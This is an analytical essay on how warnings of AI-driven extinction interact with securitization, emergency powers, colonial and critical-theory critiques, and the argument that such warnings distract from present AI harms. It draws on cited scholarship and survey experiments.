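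Aschenbrenner argued in his essay that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend perhaps six extra months on safety, while a country only a month or two ahead could not. But governments that have mobilised to win a race find it hard to stop. The Manhattan Project carried on after it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. A rival who saw the lead growing might also attack before it became decisive. Yet critics of the essay haven't shown that China would agree to slow down, or that anyone could detect cheating on an agreement. Some people who worry about extinction have come to support Aschenbrenner's approach because they think security officials are the only people in government likely to act.

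The national and humanity-wide frames don't always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft. Even if its only motive is rivalry, the same security also keeps out terrorists. The government might also require companies to limit the information their models give about making pathogens, which would protect foreigners as much as its own citizens. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that whether a government invokes the nation or humanity matters less than what it thinks it is defending against. Rivals who fear a pathogen or runaway AI have a reason to cooperate, even though their fear of each other gives them a reason to race.

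### How American institutions describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells based this conclusion partly on a study of 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts, CNN and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared.

Government texts differed sharply. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, "militarization" accounted for 10.67% of the tags and "regulation" for 3.34%. In Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report also referred to China 696 times. The most likely explanation is that the two bodies had different jobs, since defence institutions look for adversaries and civilian departments look for things to regulate. Party may also matter, because most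 of the threat-based texts came from Donald Trump's first administration, but the sample is too small to separate the two explanations.

Most of the technical experts described AI as a danger to humanity rather than to one country. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the 2023 extinction statement in this group and class it as threat-based because it mentions extinction and compares AI to nuclear war. That classification seems too strong. The statement contains no call for exceptional measures, which would be essential to securitization, and it also compares AI to pandemics, which governments manage mostly through public health.

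The study is better evidence about language than about its effects, because its authors infer those effects from earlier scholarship and don't trace what happened after each text appeared. But they make a useful distinction between AI policies that need a securitized public and policies that don't. They argue that requiring companies to report how they train and test powerful models is ordinary regulation, much like the rules for aircraft and medicines. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

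A regulation's strictness doesn't show whether it rests on an ordinary law or an exceptional power. Governments license nuclear reactors and airliners, and monitor them closely, without declaring an emergency. But Biden's mild reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to mobilise industry for defence. Anyone worried about emergency rule therefore needs to check a regulation's legal basis as well as what it requires.

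### Watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a danger that might require exceptional measures. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions are harmless or have mixed effects, but there may be a black ball, a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it unless that civilisation has changed how it governs itself. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

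If only one person in a hundred million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about eighty such people in the world. Punishing them afterwards would not save anybody, so the authorities would have to stop all of them in advance. Bostrom argues that this might require watching nearly everyone nearly all the time. He imagines a "freedom tag", a device worn around the neck that records sound and video, with software that alerts human monitors to anything suspicious. He also thinks some vulnerabilities would require much stronger global government.

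Bostrom's argument is conditional. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he admits that a tyrant could misuse a surveillance system. The argument justifies surveillance only if a dangerous technology is also cheap, easy to hide and hard to defend against. The most powerful AI systems don't meet those conditions as long as training them takes huge data centres, because inspectors can watch the buildings without watching everyone else. If training became cheap enough to do at home, the argument would apply to AI much more strongly.

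Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call his paper the most dramatic sign of where an uncritical embrace of security can lead. They have a related worry about Sears's work, which they otherwise admire. Humanity can't speak for itself, so somebody else, probably a few powerful states, has to decide what it needs. "Existential security" might then mean a "global security elite" presenting its own interests as everyone's. They also warn against combining the language of risk with emergency powers, because distant and uncertain dangers are almost unlimited in number and measures against them could spread further than anyone intended.

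Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, has written about the same danger in the history of emergency powers. He uses the term "stomp reflex" to describe how leaders who face a threat tend to restrict freedoms and gather power for themselves. *Democratising Risk*, which he wrote with Carla Zoe Cremer, criticises Bostrom's readiness to consider extreme measures against dangers that may never appear. This criticism should matter even to someone who cares only about existential risk. Total surveillance meant to prevent one existential catastrophe could lead to another, a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow and that would do permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

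Hanna Morris, who studies the media and climate change, uses the phrase "apocalyptic authoritarianism" for a pattern in American journalism since Trump's election in 2016. In these stories, journalists present the climate crisis as a reason to restore the authority of established leaders, and treat activists who want deeper social change as part of the disorder. Morris's evidence concerns what journalists write, which is far removed from governments ruling by decree. But the pattern is worth looking for in talk about AI. A speaker who warns that AI may kill us starts to treat disagreement as part of the threat when they add that anyone who opposes a crash programme, or a ban, is helping it do so.

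### From warning to decree

Warnings of extinction do not reliably lead to rule by exception, and several of the gravest led to treaties instead. In the 1950s and early 1960s, scientists and campaigners warned that nuclear testing was spreading radioactive fallout around the world and that the arms race could end in annihilation. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground, and the US Senate held hearings before approving the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer was even more ordinary. It listed chemicals, set a timetable for reducing them and let governments revise it as the science improved.

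Many abuses of emergency power began with much smaller dangers. When Congress refused to pay for the wall Trump wanted on the Mexican border, he declared a national emergency in February 2019 and took the money from elsewhere. "I didn't need to do this," he said while announcing it. *Manufactured Emergencies* (2021) reports that critics in both parties accused him of inventing an emergency to get around Congress, and that former Republican lawmakers condemned the declaration in a public letter.

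In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree during the coronavirus emergency, without setting an end date. That emergency ended in June, but the government declared another in the autumn. In May 2022, days before the pandemic emergency was due to lapse, the government declared a new one over the war in Ukraine. Hansen calls this kind of change "replacement", in which one threat stops being treated as a security issue and another takes its place.

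Trump and the Hungarian government needed only a danger that sounded urgent and a law that let them act on it, not a prediction that humanity would end. So we can't infer "rule by exception" from "existential threat" as a general rule, and avoiding talk of extinction would not have prevented either abuse.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for defenders of grave warnings, because they led to both treaties and exceptional powers. The US Congress passed an ordinary law in 1946 that put the bomb under civilian control but also made a whole field of knowledge secret by default. An American president can still order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. These powers came mainly from fear of the Soviet Union, which fits Sears's theory. But no government has ever been convinced that a technology would kill everyone within a year or two, so there is no precedent for what a government would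 do if it believed the most urgent warnings about AI.

Lawyers have tried to design emergency powers that are harder to abuse. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, argued that terrorist attacks like those of 11 September don't threaten the existence of the state but do cause panic, and that a government needs a way to reassure people without permanently restricting their rights. Under his proposal, Congress would have to authorise each emergency for a limited time, and each renewal would need a larger majority than the last, so a minority of legislators could eventually end an emergency that the president wanted to keep. By contrast, the law that Trump used to declare the border emergency in 2019 lets the president veto a resolution ending an emergency. Both houses of Congress passed such a resolution, but Trump vetoed it, and they couldn't find the two-thirds majorities to override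 him.

Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) that Ackerman was too willing to let ordinary constitutional law give way. His plan also suits a panic that fades within months better than a danger that might last for decades. If AI remained dangerous for thirty years, the safeguards would probably lapse long before the danger had passed, because renewing them would require ever larger majorities. Without the time limits, the emergency could become permanent. Controls that must last that long are better written as ordinary laws, which can remain in force for decades while still being open to court review and amendment.

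## Whose world is ending: the critical-theory objections

Even a carefully drafted law to prevent catastrophe depends on someone's idea of what a catastrophe is. Scholars of colonialism, literature and politics argue that people who warn of "the end of the world" often mean the end of their own part of it, and overlook people whose worlds have already ended. Some of these scholars think such talk leads to bad decisions, while others think it wrongs people even if it changes no decision.

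### Tests that nobody counted as war

Masahide Kato, a political scientist in Hawaii, made this argument about nuclear weapons in a 1993 article called "Nuclear Globalism". Kato noticed that military strategists and peace campaigners told much the same history, in which nuclear war had happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 and might happen again in an exchange that killed everyone. But by 1993 nuclear states had set off about 2,000 more bombs, which both groups called tests rather than war. By Kato's account, most of these bombs exploded on the lands of indigenous peoples.

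Kato argued that an explosion is an act of war if it poisons people and their land, whatever the government responsible calls it. In Kato's view, people who treat extinction as the main danger reserve the name "nuclear war" for a future event that would also reach rich countries, so their talk hides a war already under way. Kato criticised Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* for reducing nuclear catastrophe to a single final moment. The Texas Orator's *Radioactive Colonization* (2023) quotes Kato's complaint that the destruction of indigenous nations is "wiped from the consciousness of the First World".

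The locations of nuclear tests support Kato's argument. According to *Transnational Nuclear Imperialisms* (Maurer and Hogue, 2020), the first five nuclear powers all tested on indigenous land. The United States tested in Nevada and the Marshall Islands, Britain in the Australian desert, the Soviet Union in Kazakhstan and the Arctic, France in Algeria and then Polynesia, and China in Xinjiang. Maurer and Hogue also point to the last scene of *Dr. Strangelove*, in which Stanley Kubrick represented the end of the world with footage of mushroom clouds from real explosions.

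Kato objects mainly that this way of talking wrongs people whom the bombs have already hurt, because it denies them recognition. One example is the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. It mentions the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, in March 1954, and the Japanese fishermen whose boat was showered with fallout. It does not mention the islanders, who were also showered with fallout and had by then petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests.

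It is harder to show that talk of extinction also made the islanders' situation worse. Fear of fallout and annihilation helped bring about the 1963 treaty against above-ground tests, which spared people near the test sites much radiation. But the treaty also fits Kato's suspicions. The Americans kept testing underground in Nevada, on land that the Western Shoshone claim, and France, which hadn't signed, exploded bombs in the air over Polynesia until 1974. Much of the public's interest faded once fallout over rich countries had declined.

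A defender of warnings can answer that the remedy is to include the missing people, which also makes a warning stronger. Fallout alarmed the world in 1954 partly because it had already made somebody ill. Indigenous campaigners have often combined past harm with warnings about the future. In 1995 Chantal Spitz, a writer from French Polynesia, joined an antinuclear protest in Sydney on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima. She wrote a poem for the occasion that named the Japanese cities together with the Marshall Islands and the British and French test sites, and called on the marchers "to make humanity leave the nuclear age behind". Matashichi Oishi, one of the fishermen from 1954, travelled to the Marshall Islands sixty years later to meet campaigners harmed by the same bomb. *Co-Conjuration* (Yoneyama, 2023) finds similar connections in films and plays that link harm to indigenous communities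 with the wartime bombs and with reactor meltdowns.

But it matters how a speaker brings these people in. Maurer and Hogue object to turning these communities' histories into "didactic cautionary tales to be consumed by the West". Someone who mentions Bikini only to frighten Londoners about London is still using the islanders to talk about somebody else. Maurer and Hogue would rather hear what these communities did. Palau, for example, wrote the world's first antinuclear constitution in 1979, and its people had to vote on it repeatedly because the United States wanted a different result.

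### Emergencies as an excuse

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, is more concerned with what people do once they believe in a crisis. In *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020), he accepts that climate change is real and dangerous. But he argues that people who see it as a crisis tend to assume that nothing like it has happened before, which gives them a reason to ignore the past, and that they must act at once, which gives them a reason to accept harm to others as unfortunate but necessary.

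Whyte illustrates the first assumption with the relocation of indigenous communities from eroding American coasts. The United States has been moving indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century, yet journalists, scientists and politicians have described these relocations as unprecedented. People who think the problem is new don't ask the communities, who know a great deal about how such moves go wrong.

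Whyte's examples of urgency are more disturbing. In the 1950s a dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, an important indigenous fishery, at a time when politicians cited the Cold War to justify such sacrifices. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their donation, the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew". In Uganda, a Dutch foundation and the national wildlife authority planted eucalyptus on Mount Elgon to offset emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. The authority drove out the Benet people who lived there, and rangers killed more than fifty people in 2004, according to a report Whyte quotes. He also quotes a 2020 remark by an activist from the climate group Extinction Rebellion: "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

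Whyte's conclusion is largely about harm, so it depends on whether crisis talk contributed to these injustices or merely excused them, and the examples can't show which. Whyte mentions an 1856 law that let Americans seize islands rich in guano, which farmers wanted for exhausted soil, but people have also taken islands for profit without any talk of a crisis. As with emergency powers, a government that can't appeal to survival can usually find another justification. The activist's remark is better evidence because it shows someone moving directly from urgency to the view that justice must wait.

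Whyte calls his alternative coordination, meaning that people who share bonds of care, consent and reciprocity can respond together to drastic change without sacrificing one another. He calls these bonds kinship, and says they "cannot be established overnight". He admits that ecosystems may not recover in the time it takes to build such bonds.

This leaves a hard choice if a danger arrives before trust can develop. Whyte thinks that hurried action will repeat the old injustices, and that many Indigenous people don't want to save the present state of affairs anyway. That answer is reasonable for climate change, which worsens gradually and leaves people who can still repair their relationships. It is much less persuasive for extinction, because nobody would be left to repair them.

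People who warn of extinction can add that it would also kill the worst off, including the Benet, and end any chance of compensating them. Anyone who cares about them has a reason to prevent it. But a shared interest in the outcome doesn't make it fair for one group to bear the burden or for another to make all the decisions. For example, a community can want warming to stop and still refuse to have its valley flooded for hydropower.

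In an article on "white apocalyptic visions", Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury (2020) argue that much writing about the end of the world treats the survival of whiteness as if it were the survival of humanity. They use "whiteness" to mean mainly a set of political, economic and cultural structures that Europeans spread through colonisation, rather than a skin colour. They contrast this writing with fiction and scholarship by Black and indigenous authors who imagine good lives after those structures are gone.

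The critics argue that writers who warn of apocalypse wrong everyone else by mistaking the end of their own way of life for the end of the species. This objection applies to warnings about the collapse of "civilisation", since people can lose air travel and supermarkets and still have a future, but not to the claim that a pathogen or a machine would kill everyone, whatever the race or politics of the person making it. Many authors move between collapse and extinction without saying so, and readers then can't tell which they are supposed to prevent.

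### A disaster without opponents

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw objects to talk of a single threatened humanity for another reason. In "Apocalypse Forever?" (2010), he argued that the language of climate catastrophe removes the disagreement that politics consists of.

Swyngedouw's argument starts from a view of politics as open dispute between people with conflicting interests over how to organise society. He observed that apocalyptic accounts of the climate present all of humanity as the victim and carbon dioxide as the enemy, which leaves no opposing interests to dispute and nobody in particular to blame. Only technical work remains, so experts and managers take over. They adjust carbon prices and efficiency standards to prevent the catastrophe, while leaving the economy that caused it largely unchanged.

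Luccioni and LaCroix see the same depoliticisation in talk about AI. CEDA's debate file quotes a similar criticism by Marit Hammond, a scholar of environmental politics. Hammond cites researchers who think that talk of the "Anthropocene", a proposed geological age of human influence, has directed attention to "environmental rather than social change". Swyngedouw fears bad results, such as policies that protect the rich, but he also regards the loss of open disagreement as a harm in itself, even if the experts choose well.

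The 2023 statement on extinction from AI follows the pattern Swyngedouw described. It presents humanity as the potential victim and "AI" as the source of danger, and it mentions no company, although company heads signed it. But other apocalyptic appeals provoke political conflict. Greta Thunberg told the rich and powerful at Davos in 2019 to panic because "our house is on fire", and the school strikes she inspired blamed governments and oil companies by name. Bernie Sanders wants to ban what the largest AI companies are trying to build. Since 2010, climate policy has become one of the issues that most divide voters in the United States, which is hard to explain if apocalyptic talk reliably ends disagreement. Swyngedouw's objection is strongest against speakers who say that "we" are all responsible without saying who should stop doing what.

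In a later essay, "Apocalypse Now!" (2013), Swyngedouw argued that for many people the catastrophe has already happened. Wealthy people fear a future of thirst, hunger and displacement, but others already live that way, so he thought it better to take sides now than to wait for the end. This resembles Kato's point, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who notices suffering only when it threatens them. But it would be wrong to conclude that nothing worse can happen to people who have already suffered a catastrophe. A family that has lost its farm to drought is still alive and can lose far more.

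Brian Martin, a peace activist and researcher in Australia, combined several of these worries in "Critique of Nuclear Extinction" in 1982, long before he co-wrote the warning about emergency frames that debaters now quote. He estimated that a major nuclear war would kill 400 million people or more, mostly in the northern hemisphere. He found little scientific basis for the belief that it would kill everyone, and asked why so many opponents of the bomb held that belief.

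Martin suggested that some of them exaggerated to stir people into action. But the belief could also excuse inaction, since nobody needs to plan for the politics of a world without people. He also suspected that the belief reflected a white Western outlook, because the countries that would suffer most were rich ones whose citizens easily mistook their own destruction for everyone's. He thought that campaigners who appealed to leaders' common interest in survival neglected the institutions that prepare for war. All of these claims concern harm to the peace movement, which Martin wanted to succeed.

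Martin's numbers looked too low a year later, when the first studies of nuclear winter appeared. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Even that isn't extinction, so Martin's narrow claim may still be right. But most of those people would live far from the bombs, in countries that had no part in the war, which weakens the suggestion that only a Western outlook could make such a war seem like a global disaster. Such a famine also shows how a danger to nearly everyone includes the worst off, who usually go hungry first.

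### The end as a story

In *No apocalypse, not now*, a lecture at Cornell University, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida (1984) argued that nuclear war existed only in what people said and wrote about it. The bombs of 1945 had ended a conventional war, and nuclear powers had never fought one another with these weapons, so everything people knew about nuclear war came from scenarios, doctrines and novels. These accounts had real effects, because governments built missiles and trained crews in response to them. Derrida also concluded that generals and scientists had no special authority over an event without precedent, so scholars who study texts were entitled to speak about it.

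Derrida wanted people to see that in talking about nuclear war they were dealing with a story, and that a story can shape which policies seem sensible. He did not conclude that such talk is harmful or wrong. His argument is useful for understanding deterrence, which depends on each side's beliefs about what the other would do. It is weaker on expertise, because physicists could calculate what a bomb would do to a city and people in the Marshall Islands knew about fallout from experience. Derrida described nuclear war as something that had never occurred, and Kato quoted this as a prime example of how extinction talk obscures the nuclear tests.

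Writing after the Cold War, the literary scholar Peter Coviello argued in "Apocalypse from Now On" (2000) that Americans no longer imagined apocalypse as something that would strike everyone together. During the AIDS epidemic they imagined it as an affliction of other people, who then seemed to threaten a healthy "general population". Following the philosopher Michel Foucault, Coviello added that modern states claim authority by protecting the life of the population. On this view, a threat that never ends is useful to states because it justifies ever more control over the people they describe as dangerous.

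This argument is about harm, and it identifies a danger that the other critics mostly miss. Someone who speaks for "everyone" can quietly leave out the sick. But the fact that a threat is useful to governments doesn't show that they exaggerated it. In the early years of AIDS, the American government did too little, and the people at greatest risk raised the alarm themselves. The campaign group ACT UP used the slogan "Silence = Death" and pressed officials to speed up drug trials. For gay men in 1987, the government's lack of urgency was the more immediate threat.

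Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods apply this kind of criticism to research on existential risk, including risk from AI. In *Calamity Theory* (2021), they argue that the field, influenced by Nick Bostrom, mixes risk analysis with a hope that technology will carry humans beyond their present limits. They also say it neglects how much more at risk some communities are than others.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a future in which humanity survives but permanently fails to reach technological maturity. If people farmed contentedly for a million years and never developed advanced technology, Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. The definition therefore contains a view about what humanity is for, which readers who are thinking only of extinction may accept without noticing.

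In a 2002 paper Bostrom also wrote that the worst disasters so far, including the world wars and AIDS, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He called them tragic for the people affected, but he was comparing their effects on humanity's long-term future, and on that scale the comparison may be accurate. Saying this to the survivors of a genocide would still be extraordinary, which shows why critics think that ranking disasters this way is itself morally wrong. People can warn of extinction without such a ranking by pointing to the eight billion people who would die.

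### Bleak writing and radical hope

Some environmental writers go further than these warnings and say it is already too late. Roy Scranton, an American author and veteran of the Iraq war, wrote in *Learning to Die in the Anthropocene* (2015) that "this civilization is already dead". Dark Mountain, a collective of writers and artists in Britain, takes a similar view. The political theorist Mathias Thaler calls this outlook "eco-miserabilism" and defends part of it.

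Thaler (2023), in *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, argues that these writers are attacking the belief that new technology or ordinary politics will rescue the present way of life. He calls this belief "cruel optimism", Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that prevents a person from flourishing. Thaler thinks people who give it up can still have "radical hope", a hope for something good that they can't yet describe. He compares people with this hope to prison abolitionists, who know what they want to end without a complete plan for what should follow.

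If Thaler is right, bleak writing can avoid Swyngedouw's objection, because it declares the existing order finished instead of asking experts to preserve it. Thaler also quotes Whyte's remark that indigenous people already live in their "ancestors' dystopia", and says the eco-miserabilists accept it.

Andreas Malm, who supports sabotage against fossil-fuel companies, makes the most direct attack. He says that people who believe it is too late will stop trying to cut emissions, and so help make their prediction come true. Thaler concedes much of this, agreeing that rejecting all activism helps business as usual continue and that every fraction of a degree still matters. He also accuses the eco-miserabilists of confusing the end of one civilisation with human extinction.

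Thaler acknowledges that his reading contradicts many of these authors' own statements. Scranton wrote in 2016 that "we don't need more politics. We need more hospice", which few people would find encouraging. Thaler interprets the texts but presents no evidence that readers come away with radical hope rather than despair.

Radical hope also has nothing to offer after everyone has died, though it can help people face the end of a world in the sense that Kato and Whyte have in mind. The philosopher Jonathan Lear developed the idea from the life of Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow Nation, who lived through the destruction of his people's way of life and trusted that something good would emerge. Thaler notes that critics dispute Lear's history, and takes no position on whether Plenty Coups was right to cooperate with the US government and accept life on a reservation. Even if he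 was, his hope depended on the Crow surviving.

J. L. Schatz, a critical scholar who coached debate at Binghamton University, defended apocalyptic politics without asking anyone to give up. "The Importance of Apocalypse" (2012) argues that scholars who want people to rethink their treatment of nature should keep using images of environmental catastrophe, because these show where everyday habits lead. In Schatz's view, critics who refuse to mention that outcome make the habits easier to defend. But authorities can also use frightening images to sell a technical fix, so Schatz thought the speaker must also question the ways of thinking that produced the danger. This combination is close to the permutation that debaters offer. For nuclear weapons, it would mean describing both the war that could starve billions and the islanders whom the bombs have already poisoned, and asking who decided to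 build the bombs.

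## Whether talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now

Schatz advises speakers to describe both a coming catastrophe and the people a technology has already hurt. But both causes need attention, money and laws, and many critics think there isn't enough for both. The distraction argument is that talk of extinction by AI takes attention or resources from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the badly paid work behind its training data. Unlike most objections from critical theory, this one leads to predictions about surveys, budgets and laws that people can check.

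### Who makes the argument

In the interview *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), the computer scientist and DAIR founder Timnit Gebru recalled that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI and suggested that climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Anyone who ranks dangers by whether they could kill everyone will put a false arrest or a polluted river near the bottom.

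Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, ranging from transhumanism, which hopes to enhance humans with technology, to longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have roots in eugenics and inspired the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any mental task. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups, and their builders talk of "safety" to "evade accountability". TIME reports a related charge that followers of these ideologies will tolerate poverty and inequality if that makes a safe outcome "fractionally more likely".

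In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label “TESCREAL” is informative. The distraction argument doesn't depend on the label. A company could use talk of safety to avoid awkward questions whatever its founders believed, and an idea with shameful origins might still take no funding from other work.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp try to explain why the two concerns compete. They accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could inform each other. But they think this is no longer possible once people multiply stakes by probability, as Baum and Barrett do, because extinction then outweighs any violation of a living person's rights and "one framework is designed to override the other".

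That conclusion follows from strict multiplication, but many people who fear extinction don't reason so strictly. Müller and Spielkamp also weaken their own case by suggesting that human rights violations could erode democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against existential threats. If that is plausible, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to protect rights.

Lennard's argument relies on timing. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid AI's known harms, whatever the executives believe. But a convenient distraction can fail, and seven weeks later Duran wrote that voters in the midterm elections had dealt Silicon Valley a "crushing blow". On the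 day Lennard's essay appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, gave readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* nearly the opposite advice: "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

### What would have to be true

Critics usually make the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, where they rarely spell out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, which the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published in March 2026, rebuild it from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

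- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from the harms AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the growth and the fear of AI. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy in their fields, usually by playing down dangers. Companies also respond to present harms when their brands suffer. After Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the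 company took the feature offline. More investment wouldn't necessarily hurt work on present harms either, since some of it could pay for that work.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The reconstruction makes the argument easier to defeat than it needs to be, because it requires all four effects and fails if any one is missing. A critic could drop the claim about investment and argue only that lawmakers have limited time. A company that reacts to embarrassing pictures may still ignore a harm its customers never see, such as low pay for the people who label its data. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean the training data, which might do nothing to stop a system from escaping control.

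Critics also use "distraction" for several effects that can occur separately. Talk of extinction might change what the public worries about, where money and experts go, or what lawmakers work on. People can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but grant money and hearing time used for one issue are not available for another.

### What the public worries about

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on public concern. It reports three online experiments from 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder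 to pick out flattering results afterwards.

Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different topics in the same tone.

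Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or "be capable of causing" it. They realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

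The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from those of the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a figure below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
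|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
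| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people take its immediate harms less seriously, and in the first experiment they also made those harms seem more plausible. The only result that favours the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points on the ten-point scale in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, whose results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

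Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. They may have doubted the scenarios, or taken "significant" to mean something other than the number of people harmed.

These results are evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people worry less about other harms, but they don't show what years of such headlines would do. The experiment also didn't test whether stories about extinction might distract people by displacing other stories. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to take another story off it, but the existential group didn't read about extinction in place of bias, because the control group hadn't read about bias either. And since participants rated each harm separately, they could rate all of them highly without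 choosing between them. The paper's title includes the unqualified claim that the narratives "do not distract", but Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

Weaker evidence from outside the laboratory mostly supports the same conclusion. In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to the people worried about extinction, found that Google searches for leading critics such as Gebru and Whittaker, and for the organisations that share their concerns, had mostly held steady or risen since that spring's warnings. He also estimated how searches for existential risk affected other searches. When they rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for copyright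 fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. He found no clear effect on searches for most other topics. He admits that his model leaves out other influences, and the excitement over ChatGPT could have raised interest in all these topics at once.

News editors don't seem to have stopped covering present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared press coverage with the research literature and found that journalists emphasized tangible harms to society more than researchers did. Misinformation ranked seventh among the risks researchers discussed but was more prominent in the news.

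### Where the money and the experts go

None of this shows how funders spend their money. A few donors pay for much of the research on AI's dangers, and a foundation's board can move millions of dollars without consulting the public.

Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Grunewald reports far less funding for organisations that work on present harms, but it was growing. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timeframe.

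The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may have had little to do with warnings published in the spring. Grunewald's list also includes $1 million that the MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR in 2021, with no later grant to replace it. And an organisation can receive more money while its field's share of funding falls. Suppose funders spend $100 million on AI's dangers, including $40 million for work on present harms. If alarm about extinction raises the total to $150 million but cuts the share for present harms to 30%, that work receives $45 million. Whether alarm helped or distracted then depends on whether one measures the amount or the share.

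To decide between them, we need to know where the extra money would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy also funded malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so its grants for AI safety may have taken more money from those causes than from DAIR. That would still be a harm caused by the warnings, but not the one that critics of AI usually have in mind.

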